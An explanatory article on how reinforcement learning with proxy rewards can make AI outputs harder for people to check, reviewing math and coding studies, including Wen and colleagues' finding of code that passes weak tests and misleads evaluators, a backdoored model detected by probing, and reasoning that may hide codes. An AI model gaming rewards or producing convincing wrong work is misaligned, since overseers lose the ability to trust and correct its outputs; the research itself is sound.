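# How training can make AI outputs harder for people to check

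## What legibility is and why a reward can wear it away

Legibility is how well a given reader, in a given time, can tell whether a piece of text is correct and find its errors. It has become a concern in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because the training that makes these models more capable can also make their work harder to check. A model may learn to reach the right answer in mathematics through reasoning that no reader can follow, or to write arguments with faults that the people approving them miss. This can happen without any developer intending it, if training rewards correct answers or approval but not how easily readers can check the work.

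### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities for what comes next. It first learns those probabilities from a large body of existing text. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this stage into three parts: imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and training on tasks where a program can check the result. The last two use reinforcement learning.

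In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule for producing outputs. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and each output receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make outputs with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. This cycle repeats many times. During training, developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, which let them compare early and late behaviour.

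The reward can come from several sources. One is human approval, where people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. People are too slow and costly to score every output in training, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against those predictions. An automatic answer check is simpler. A program compares the final answer with a known one, or runs tests on the code, and returns 1 or 0.

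Many questions in medicine or science have no single answer to compare outputs with, so developers increasingly use a rubric grader, a model that scores outputs against a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate the reward. Each criterion has a weight, the grader decides whether the output meets it, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria weigh 5, 3 and 2 and the grader credits the first and last, the reward is 0.7. Criteria can also describe faults, in which case an output earns the weight by avoiding them. Developers may also ask specialists to judge outputs from later checkpoints, to see whether the grader is still reliable.

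All these scores are proxy rewards: they stand in for what the developers want, which is usually something closer to "correct, useful and honest".

### Measuring legibility by the reader

Published definitions of legibility differ. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for reasoning that is clear and easy to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out the inconsistency and lists other versions, such as whether a person can follow the text or whether an AI judge finds meaningless passages in it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) and states that it covers only readability, not correctness.

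A readability score is easy to collect, but it misses text that everyone can follow but whose mistake nobody spots. That case matters most for checking, and a test of readers' performance catches it. Researchers give readers an output and a time limit, ask whether the output is correct, and compare the answers with the truth. Kirchner and colleagues used this approach, recording how often readers were right and how long they needed, and noted that it is only one of many possible measures.

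A reader's accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of legibility. Suppose that 90 of 100 solutions are correct and a reader accepts all 100. The reader is right 90% of the time but has detected no errors. If the policy improves and 95 solutions are correct, the same reader's accuracy rises to 95% with no gain in legibility. The reader's false positive rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs accepted as correct, is 100% in both cases. The measure should also account for time, since a reader with a week may find an error that a reader with three minutes will not.

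In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) sort false statements about images this way. Five people judge each item, with a 20-second limit. An error counts as obvious if at least 80% of them judge correctly. It counts as elusive if at most 40% do, or if 60% do but the median response takes more than 12 seconds. For example, calling a visibly cloudy sky "clear and cloudless" is an obvious error, while calling a boat "wooden" is an elusive one when the picture gives little clue to its material.

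A text's legibility therefore depends on who is reading it. An expert may easily check a proof that a student cannot. Legibility is called checkability, which has a formal definition, when the reader is a specified verifier that must accept correct outputs and must not be fooled by incorrect ones of the same kind.

### Correct, convincing, well written, faithful

An output can be correct even if people can barely read it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check each logical step. The non-profit that develops Lean ran this check and confirmed that the proof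 is correct, but it is close to illegible to a human reader.

Convincingness is how strongly a judge believes an output is correct, whether or not it is. Outputs are legible when the judge finds the correct ones convincing and the incorrect ones unconvincing. Training that makes both equally convincing therefore lowers legibility, even if readers report that the outputs have become clearer. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers of mathematics too, which gave readers a warning, and that AI has "broken that signal".

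A fluent output can still be illegible. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer security. A model argued that null characters (markers that end a piece of text in some programming languages) hidden inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory, so that copying the string would overflow that memory. The argument is wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A jury of AI judges, who had the code and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis, while human reviewers rejected it. Although the analysis read well to the jury, it was legible only to the human reviewers.

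A well-styled text can still be hard to check. Lambert describes training on human preferences as largely a matter of style, including tone and formatting. Headings and lists can help people read faster without making a misused number easier to notice. Brevity can even make checking harder, because a concise text may leave out the steps that a weaker reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues give the example of the reasoning "the answer is 5", which has no repetition or wasted words but gives the reader nothing to check.

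Faithfulness is a property of the reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) follows the common definition, under which a trace is faithful if it accurately describes the model's internal computation. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they test it through behaviour, for instance by checking whether someone who has read the trace can predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. Davies and Bearman list three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and construct reasons afterwards. It may need to write the text to carry out its computation, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the choice and order of words may carry a hidden code.

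Kirchner and colleagues note that a model can give a solution that people can check without giving a faithful account of its reasoning, and vice versa. For example, someone who guesses a theorem and later writes a clean proof has produced a checkable argument but not a faithful record of the discovery. A faithful record, including the false starts, might be much harder to check.

### When the reward does not depend on readability

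An answer check specifies what result a model must reach but not how. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bug fix that replaces a whole function with a correct but unrecognisable one. The fix passes every test and earns the full reward, but a programmer may find it of little use.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the point mathematically. Write x for the prompt, z for the reasoning trace and y for the correct final answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the policy's expected reward on that prompt is its probability of giving y:

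π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The sum runs over all possible traces, and no term in it measures whether a person could read z. A policy that reasons in plain English and one that reasons in a private shorthand earn the same reward if they reach the right answer equally often. Any phrase that happens to precede a correct answer shares in the credit, including a strange one. Sullivan and Koller prove that under such a reward there is no upper limit on how far a policy's language can move from human language, whereas training by imitation of a fixed set of examples has a finite limit. (They measure distance by KL divergence, which captures how poorly one probability distribution matches another.)

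That theorem shows that drift is possible. It covers any sequence of checkpoints whose reward never falls, but real training is more constrained. A real run starts from fairly human text, moves in small steps, and often includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. Sullivan and Koller accept that the reward permits drift without causing it. They hypothesize that drift appears mainly on tasks that are new to the model, where training has to produce new behaviour instead of bringing out behaviour the model already has.

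Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reachable reward. This is weaker than a proof that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy, because their measure of drift counts the final answer along with the trace. A policy can therefore "drift" just by giving correct answers more often than human text would, even if its reasoning text is unchanged. They acknowledge this, but reply that when a trace leads to a different answer, its meaning has changed too. They may be right, but experiments are still needed to show whether readable traces reduce accuracy in practice.

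### When the reward comes from a judge

Here the reward depends on how a reader judges the text, and readers make mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and the proxy score used in training. People in a hurry take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on their ratings can inherit these weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues report that rubric graders have weaknesses too. A grader may give credit when an answer supplies only one of two required elements, or read a claim into the text that isn't there.

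A small sum shows what training does with such mistakes. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? The answer is 45. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) prints two wrong solutions, both from a model that researchers had deliberately rewarded for wrong answers that convince a checker. In outline they run:

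- Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 36.
- Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15, so her father is 5 × 15 = 75.

The error in the solution that ends in 36 is obvious, since 5 × 9 is not 36. Every multiplication in the solution that ends in 75 is right, but the first step uses the father's multiple, 5, instead of Aliya's age. A judge who checks the arithmetic without rereading the question will accept it.

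Suppose, with invented figures, that a hurried judge accepts the 36 solution 10% of the time and the 75 solution 60% of the time, and that acceptance earns a reward of 1. If the policy writes the two equally often, the average reward is 0.35. The 36 solution earns 0.25 less than this on average and the 75 solution 0.25 more, so training makes the obvious slip in the first rarer and the buried slip in the second more common. The policy is still wrong every time and the judge is as careful as before, but the judge's false positive rate rises from 35% towards 60% as the 75 solution replaces the 36 solution.

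An automatic check would have rejected both 36 and 75. If the policy also wrote the correct solution and the judge accepted it 95% of the time, that solution would earn a higher average reward than either, which is why human feedback often does improve models. The danger is greatest on problems where the right answer is hard to find and a plausible wrong one is easy to find.

For legibility to fall, whatever fools the proxy must also fool the human reader. If a policy exploits the proxy with text that any person would reject on sight, people notice the failure. Wen and colleagues consider fooling both to be harder for a model and more harmful. This is plausible when the proxy has learned from human ratings, because the proxy and the reader may then share blind spots.

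### When limits and settings distort the text

Practical choices about training also affect the text, even when the reward is mechanical and involves no judge. Developers usually cap output length to save computing time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes one configuration in which a cap of 1,024 tokens cut off roughly 90% of outputs. An unfinished output scored zero for correctness however good its reasoning, so training could teach the model little except to finish in time and in the right format.

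A reward for shortness works differently, by encouraging the policy to drop steps. The policy can drop steps it can do internally without doing worse, but a weaker reader may need exactly those steps. This harm is possible but not certain. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* found cases where training for shorter reasoning did not harm faithfulness or monitorability, though neither is the same as legibility.

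Sampling settings act earlier, by affecting which outputs the policy tries. At a high temperature, for example, the policy samples less probable tokens more often, so the reward selects from a pool with more odd text. An experimenter who finds strange text late in training has to ask whether the reward, a cap or a sampling setting produced it.

The causes can overlap, but they tend to hurt readers in different ways. Drifting or compressed text is slow to read, and readers usually know that they don't understand it. Text shaped by a judge's mistakes can be pleasant to read, and readers may come away confident in something false.

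### Why the problem grows with the model

A teacher who finds a student's solution muddled can redo the sum, which takes a minute. But a reader who could not have solved the problem has to judge the answer mostly from the text. Kirchner and colleagues study this second case by assuming a verifier that cannot produce a solution without the stronger model's help.

Greater accuracy does not remove the difficulty of checking outputs, because the errors that disappear first may be the ones that judges could catch. Suppose an early checkpoint makes 20 errors in 100 answers and the judge catches 15, so 5 get through. A later checkpoint makes only 8 errors in 100 answers, but the judge catches 2, so 6 get through even though the later checkpoint is far more accurate.

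One reply is to have machines check the outputs, as Lean did for the Riemann hypothesis. In mathematics this is a strong reply to doubts about correctness, but people still have to understand the proofs that pass. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, did not match the Lean code released alongside it. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but mathematicians who study the paper are studying a different argument from the one that passed the check. Most of what people ask of language models, from medical advice to program design, has no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to read the output.

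## Mathematics solutions rewarded only for the right answer

Research on this problem largely began in July 2024, when Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on grade-school math word problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model got better at the problems, but people got worse at judging its solutions. The team ran this training as a baseline for a method that teaches models to write checkable solutions.

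Easy problems are useful here because nearly every adult can follow the mathematics, so if readers struggle with a solution, the likely cause is how it is written.

### How the solutions changed

The model belonged to the GPT-4 family. Before the reinforcement learning, the team lightly trained it on mathematical text that included human-written proofs and derivations, so it began with a fairly human style. OpenAI notes that the model had not gone through the extensive post-training that a commercial chatbot receives. The problems came from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems, and from another 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated.

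The reward came from an automatic answer check, with a small penalty for diverging from the starting model. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the trained model's accuracy was about 80%.

The solutions grew longer during training because the model began solving each problem in several ways within a single solution. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the change with one solution from 3,000 training steps and one from 7,000 (each step updates the model once). They found the solutions from late in training largely unintelligible, even though the model still produced the correct answer.

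The paper does not test why the model repeated itself. One plausible reason is that a second calculation gave the model another chance to reach the right answer, and the reward did not penalize extra length.

The strange style did not reduce the model's accuracy until around 8,000 steps, when the solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply. The length cap probably did not cause the style, which was already there at 7,000 steps. But the drop shows how long the solutions had become, which matters for the human test because the contractors had very little time to read them.

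### The contractors' task

The team took solutions to GSM8K test problems from the starting model and from the checkpoints at 3,000 and 7,000 steps. For each problem and checkpoint, they collected up to one correct solution and one incorrect one. They dropped problems on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong. Each contractor therefore saw a balanced mix, and someone who approved every solution would be right only half the time.

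Seventy-five contractors judged the solutions, which the team assigned at random. They had 45 seconds for each one and answered "True" or "False". The instructions told them to:

- judge the whole solution and not just its answer
- forgive clumsy language and concentrate on the mathematics
- work without scratch paper, a calculator or the internet
- make a best guess if time ran out.

The team also warned contractors in the instructions that they might not have time to read everything, and that this was deliberate. It paid them for completing tasks, did not tell them whether their judgments were right, and limited each person to four hours to reduce learning and fatigue. It then excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

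The study collected 15,983 judgments, a little over 200 per person. These include judgments of solutions from models the team trained to be checkable, so the comparison between the starting model and the correctness-only model uses only some of them.

One of the tasks gives a sense of the work. A container holds five animals, and the reader has to find the total weight from clues such as "10 pounds less than a yellow snake". The solution reaches the right total, 260 pounds. On the way, however, it states that the pink frog "is a green toad", adds the weights in a long chain of nested sums, and gives the final answer as "260 ill". A contractor had to decide whether the line about the toad was bad English, which the instructions forgave, or bad mathematics. The problem and solution together run to well over 200 words, which is a lot to read and check in 45 seconds. (The team does not specify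 which model wrote this solution.)

### What happened to accuracy and time

Contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the starting model wrote them, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues plot these results but don't print the numbers. The clearest published figure is in OpenAI's summary of the work, which reports "nearly twice as many errors" in judging highly optimised solutions as in judging less optimised ones.

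The ratio alone doesn't show how reliable the contractors were. If their errors rose from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100, they would still be useful checkers, but if errors rose from 25 in 100 to 50 in 100, they would do no better than guessing.

The accuracy figure also doesn't establish that the trained model's wrong solutions had become more convincing, because it isn't a false positive rate. A contractor confused by the text might just as easily have rejected a correct solution as accepted a wrong one.

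The time figure probably understates the slowdown. It is the average time contractors took to reach a correct judgment, so it leaves out solutions they failed to judge correctly, and the time limit kept any judgment from taking much more than 45 seconds.

The team also grouped the problems by how often the model solved them. Contractors' accuracy fell most on the problems that the model could not reliably solve. This is the most worrying detail in the study, because these are the problems where readers most need to check the answer. When a model solves a problem almost every time, a reader who doesn't check will rarely accept a wrong answer.

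### Unreadable, or only slow to read?

A solution that takes longer to check is less legible to someone with 45 seconds, but it still matters whether they could check it if they had more time. A company can pay people to spend longer reading, but the extra time helps little if the text makes no sense.

The human test can't settle this, because slowness alone could produce the reported result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contractor is right 90% of the time after finishing a solution and 50% of the time when guessing. With short solutions, the contractor always finishes and makes 10 errors in 100. With longer ones, the contractor finishes only three-quarters of them and guesses on the rest:

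0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80

That makes 20 errors in 100, twice as many as before, although every solution would have been clear to a reader with more time.

The larger drop on difficult problems also doesn't show whether the late solutions were unintelligible or just long, since solutions to difficult problems may be longer. The evidence that they were unintelligible is the team's own reading of them. That is reasonable evidence, and anyone can look at the printed examples, but it is much weaker than thousands of timed judgments. A direct test would be to give some contractors the same solutions with no time limit and see whether their accuracy recovered.

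A later experiment suggests that 45 seconds is a short time to check even an ordinary solution. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked solutions to GSM8K problems, many with planted errors. The solutions had only four to seven steps, but people who read them as plain text took 64.7 seconds on average and were right 73.5% of the time. Their task was harder than that of OpenAI's contractors because they also had to identify the faulty step, so the times are not directly comparable.

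Zhou and colleagues showed other participants the same kind of reasoning as a diagram, with each step linked to the next. These participants were right 85.6% of the time and took 57.9 seconds. Layout alone can therefore affect speed and accuracy. A model that solves a problem three ways in one block of text could make checking harder even if every sentence is understandable.

### Other explanations for the fall

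Training may have changed the errors as well as the writing, perhaps by removing the crude mistakes first and leaving the subtler ones. The team used only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which may have added to this effect. If the team applied that rule to each checkpoint separately, the late model's problems would have been harder on average, because that model had stopped failing on the easy ones.

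This would still be a loss of legibility, but it would need a different remedy. Although clearer prose helps a reader who can't follow the text, it may do little for one who follows every line but overlooks a subtle misreading of the question.

The contractors' instructions also did not match how the team scored their judgments. Contractors had to assess the whole solution, but the team counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the known one. A contractor who answered "False" because of faulty reasoning behind a right answer would have followed the instructions and been marked wrong.

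People do notice such faults. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked 195 people in the United States to solve and grade problems based on GSM8K. The researchers gave some solutions the right answer but flawed reasoning, such as by removing or shuffling steps or replacing the argument with a circular one. Participants graded 74.5% of these correctly, compared with 83.1% of sound solutions and 80.3% of solutions with wrong answers. When the flaw was a missing step, they did little better than chance.

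Suppose that a contractor judges 100 solutions, of which 50 have the right final answer and 8 of those 50 reach it through faulty working. If the contractor catches 6 of the 8, roughly the rate that Sun and colleagues found, the scoring counts those 6 judgements as errors. Such solutions may well become more common from one checkpoint to the next, as the working turns into nonsense while the answers stay right. Some of the measured fall in accuracy would then come from the scoring.

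None of these explanations invalidates the result. Contractors became slower as well as less accurate, and the team saw the text deteriorate. But "nearly twice as many errors" is best read as the combined effect of longer and stranger text, possibly subtler errors, and some imperfect labels, which the study was not designed to separate.

### How much depended on the setup

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, and that its problems are fairly easy and have standard solutions. On harder problems, the model might need to keep its intermediate steps orderly, which would limit the drift toward unclear solutions. But readers would also be less able to work out the answer themselves when a solution was unclear.

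The model's starting point also matters. It had learned from human derivations, so its solutions began close to human writing and could become much harder to check. The team repeated its checkability training with a model that had no special mathematical preparation and saw similar training behaviour, but it did not repeat the human test of solutions trained only for correctness.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also finds that rewarding answers does not ensure reasoning that others can verify, but it reports that reasoning becomes more verifiable during reinforcement learning if the model first imitates good examples. OpenAI's model had some preparation of this kind and its solutions still became hard to read, so starting with human-like examples does not guarantee readable solutions. The two measures differ, though, because the 2026 paper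 tests whether the reasoning leads a verifier to the same answer, while OpenAI's contractors judged whether a solution was sound.

Kirchner and colleagues concede that they might also have chosen an earlier checkpoint that was less accurate but more legible, and that they know of no principled rule for choosing one. The choice is hard in practice because measuring legibility to people takes dozens of contractors, whereas a program can measure accuracy at any checkpoint at almost no cost. A team that watches only accuracy would see no reason to stop training until the solutions reached the length cap.

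A stronger penalty for straying from the starting model might also have preserved the style, though perhaps with lower accuracy. The team used the default settings from ChatGPT's post-training and did not tune them thoroughly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding only correctness can make solutions harder to check under ordinary settings, but it only weakly indicates how often this happens.

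### No repeat on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the human measurement on a newer model. In the closest follow-up, Kim and Lee trained an older and much smaller model, Llama-2-7b-chat, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 9.6% to 57.0%, but they did not test whether people could check its solutions.

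*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested how well people understand the text that AI models write while reasoning. Eighty participants answered questions about such text and got only 29% right. They sped up over the session without becoming less accurate, which suggests that fatigue did not cause the low score. The study did not test whether participants could find errors in the reasoning, and it did not compare a model before and after training.

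Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to decide which text to show people. In OpenAI's experiment, the same text was both the model's working and its explanation to the reader. Newer reasoning models usually work through a problem at length and then write a separate answer. Kirchner and colleagues anticipated this arrangement, suggesting that one model could solve the problem and another could turn the working into a readable justification. Their finding applies most directly to the working, because a reward for correctness alone leaves that text free to change. A newer model's final answer could stay clear even if its working became as hard to follow as the solutions at 7,000 steps.

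## Code that passes the checks but is harder to read

Programmers check code by reading it and running it. A wrong program can get past them if its error is hard to spot in the code, or if it gives the right output on the few inputs they have time to try. Wen and colleagues studied both problems in September 2024 and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

### Misleading that no developer intended

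Earlier researchers had deliberately produced models that mislead people by telling a model to deceive, training it on examples of bad behaviour, or building a reward that was easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry. They wanted to know whether *unintended* sophistry also occurs, where developers follow ordinary practice and the model still gets better at convincing people without getting better at the task. "Unintended" refers to what the developers intended. It doesn't imply that the model plans to deceive anyone, only that training has favoured outputs that people wrongly accept.

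The difference may affect how well bad behaviour can be detected. A technique called probing looks for signs of such behaviour in the numbers that a model computes internally. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared, and probing that model scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the model from Wen and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that a model trained in the ordinary way may simply be wrong, with no internal sign of deception for a probe to detect.

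### A reward that imitates a hurried tester

The problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming puzzles. Each puzzle has an average of 34 unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output. The team counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it ran a pilot to see how people check code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. The team therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. It counted a test as simpler if more of the starting model's programs passed it.

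This reward, which was based on two easy tests, predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than the code's actual correctness did. Its correlation with those verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The correlation for actual correctness was only 0.49.

The paper's title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but no human feedback went into this training. The programming experiment is closer to the common practice of rewarding code for passing tests, though it used very few tests, so it is better evidence about small test suites than about human preferences.

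The team trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate reference solutions, and then used reinforcement learning with the two-test reward on 2,165 problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs written before and after the reinforcement learning. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it. They rated their confidence that the program was correct in steps of 25%, and the team counted anything above 50% as approval. To encourage effort, the team paid $9 for a confident correct judgment and $1 for a confident mistake.

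After training, the evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed. Their judgments became less reliable:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs approved (false positive rate) | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

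The false positive rate is the most informative of these figures because it measures whether wrong answers became more convincing, which OpenAI's mathematics study could not show. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise cannot be explained by the model failing different problems.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation too. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. They also stayed somewhat wary, mostly giving the misleading programs 75% confidence instead of 100%. Nine of the ten became less accurate. But the group was small, and the statistical test for the change gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

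### How evaluators moved from reading to testing

The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. A helper function is a named block of code that does one part of the job, so a reader can check it separately. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent routes through a piece of code. In simple cases it is one more than the number of decision points, so a function with one loop and two "if" statements scores 4.

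Wen and colleagues compared the programs with the evaluators' explanations of their verdicts. Evaluators could often find the fault by reading when the code was neatly divided, but they had trouble following the logic of tangled code and relied on tests instead. They typically wrote three to five tests, all of which the incorrect program passed.

In one example, the starting model put its main decision in a short function called `check`, where an evaluator could easily find the error. The trained model's program for the same problem had no helper functions, only nested loops and conditions. It passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

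In another example, people queue for 25-ruble cinema tickets, and each person has a single bill of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The program has to work out whether a clerk who starts with no money can serve them in order and give everyone change. A correct solution only needs to track how many 25s and 50s the clerk has. A customer with a 50 needs a 25 back, and a customer with a 100 needs either a 50 and a 25 or three 25s.

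The starting model's program looked at the bills of the previous two customers instead of counting what was in the till. A person could reject it quickly, because the first people in the queue do not have two customers ahead of them and the program would refer to places outside the list. (In Python, such a reference often reads from the other end of the list instead of crashing, which is also wrong.)

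The trained model's program avoided that slip by checking that an earlier customer existed. It kept a running count, but mixed it with several overlapping conditions about the last one or two bills. The program was still wrong, because whether the clerk can give change depends on all the bills in the till. The evaluator had no obvious slip to find and wrote five tests, all of which the program passed.

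The code in that example changed in three ways. It was harder to follow, lacked the kind of error that people look for first, and did well on simple tests. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Someone who only tests a program will miss its errors, however clearly it is written, if the model has learned to pass the tests that such a person writes. Poor readability adds to the harm only when the evaluator would otherwise have read the code and found the fault. The evaluators' comments suggest that this sometimes happened. Someone could measure the effect of readability by rewriting the trained model's wrong programs in a clear style, without changing what they do, and seeing whether evaluators caught more of the errors.

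It is also unclear why the code became tangled, since tidy and messy programs earned the same reward if they passed the two tests. One plausible reason is that weak tests reward programs that handle easy inputs as special cases. Such a program may need more branches than one that uses a general method, but it can be much easier for a small model to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for passing all the APPS tests. The programs became more correct, the false positive rate rose much less, and the evaluators' confidence matched the truth better, so the weak tests probably caused most of the misleading effect. But this comparison measured evaluators' judgments and not the structure of the code, so it doesn't show whether a full set of tests would also have kept the programs readable.

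### Did the token limits make the code dense?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reanalyzed the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and pointed to a different cause. They found two limits in the experiments' code that the original paper had not mentioned. The training pipeline cut off each programming problem after 384 tokens, which truncated about a third of them. It also stopped the model's output at 384 tokens, enough for perhaps a few dozen lines of Python.

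The output limit could have encouraged dense code. A helper function uses extra tokens for its name, its inputs and the line that calls it. If those tokens push a program past the limit, it gets no reward, while a cramped version that fits can get the full reward. Training would then favour programs without helper functions, regardless of the human evaluators' weaknesses.

A limit on length explains the missing helper functions better than it explains the higher complexity, because extra branches use tokens too. But moving the same decisions from three small functions into one large one raises the large function's complexity, even though the program makes no new decisions. A length limit could therefore produce some of both changes.

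The cut-off problems could also help explain why correctness barely improved while approval rose. A model that sees only the first part of a problem may be unable to solve it, although it can sometimes guess a program that works on easy inputs.

These limits probably don't account for the whole result. The run that rewarded passing all the tests likely used the same limits, yet its false positive rate rose far less, so the number of tests must have mattered too. The reanalysis therefore challenges the claim that human-like rewards make code unreadable more than it challenges the claim that weak tests make wrong code convincing.

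According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that truncation and limited information are part of a realistic setup. This is a fair point about practice, since developers with little computing power do cut long texts. But if a length limit caused the dense code, the study shows something different, because a developer could fix much of the problem by raising the limit.

Chandna and colleagues focused most of their new experiments on the question-answering half of the paper, where the flaws were more severe. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so the programming result has been neither replicated nor refuted. A decisive test would be to retrain the model with room for complete problems and long programs, then measure both the code and the evaluators' errors.

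### Later experiments that changed the training

Much has been written since then about the quality of AI-written code, but little of it can show how training affects that quality. To show this, a study has to compare the same model before and after training, or two training runs that differ in one respect. Comparing AI code with human code is not enough, nor is comparing models from different companies, because those models also differ in size, training text and tools.

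Reward models often give long answers higher scores, and GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, has a bias that can lengthen answers, especially wrong ones. Either might lead to bloated code, but Kadam (2026) knew of no study that had tested this directly when writing *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code.

The comparison closest to this question comes from Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*. They trained small models on 200 Python problems, once with a reward for correct and properly formatted code and once with an additional reward for quality. An automatic analyser looked for faults such as unused code, excessive branching and security weaknesses, and weighted each by severity. If W is the total weight, the quality score is

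1 / (1 + W)

Code with no detected faults scores 1, while code with one low-severity fault (weight 1) and one medium-severity fault (weight 2.5) scores 1/4.5, or about 0.22.

People then compared pairs of programs from the two versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, without knowing which version wrote which. They preferred the code from the quality-trained version in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. In a printed example, the code from the version trained without the quality reward imports a mathematics library it never uses. The quality-trained version's code omits the import and labels the types of its inputs and outputs.

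This shows that a reward based on tests can leave code less pleasant to work with than it could have been. It doesn't show that such a reward made the code worse than it was before training, because both models in the comparison had been trained. The judges also chose the code they thought was higher quality, and nobody measured whether they could find errors in it.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began leaving long chains of thought in code comments during reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Comments are meant to explain code to the next programmer, so a stream of working notes can bury the useful ones. The habit appeared even though the run already included rewards for coding style. Cursor monitors for such habits and adds rewards to discourage them when needed. This is a developer's observation, not a controlled experiment, but it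 comes from a large commercial model.

Weak tests have remained a problem in more recent training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) took bug-fixing tasks whose tests a model could pass without fixing the bug, and strengthened the tests. It then compared training on the same 4,889 tasks with the original and the stricter tests. After 250 steps, the run with the original tests had retired 40.9% of its tasks as mastered, compared with 29.0% for the run with stricter tests. Part of the first run's apparent progress came from false successes. The comparison concerns correctness, not readability, but it confirms on realistic tasks that weak tests can reward code that only appears to work.

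Training can also make an agent's work easier to check. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files and running commands.) *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured the tests that a coding agent wrote on 270 bug reports, before and after reinforcement learning with a reward that took account of how well the agent verified its own work. An assertion makes a test fail if a stated condition is false. In the main run, the median number of assertions per test rose from 0 to 11, while test length fell from 42 lines to 33. A test without assertions may run a lot of code and check almost nothing, so the shorter tests give a reviewer more evidence.

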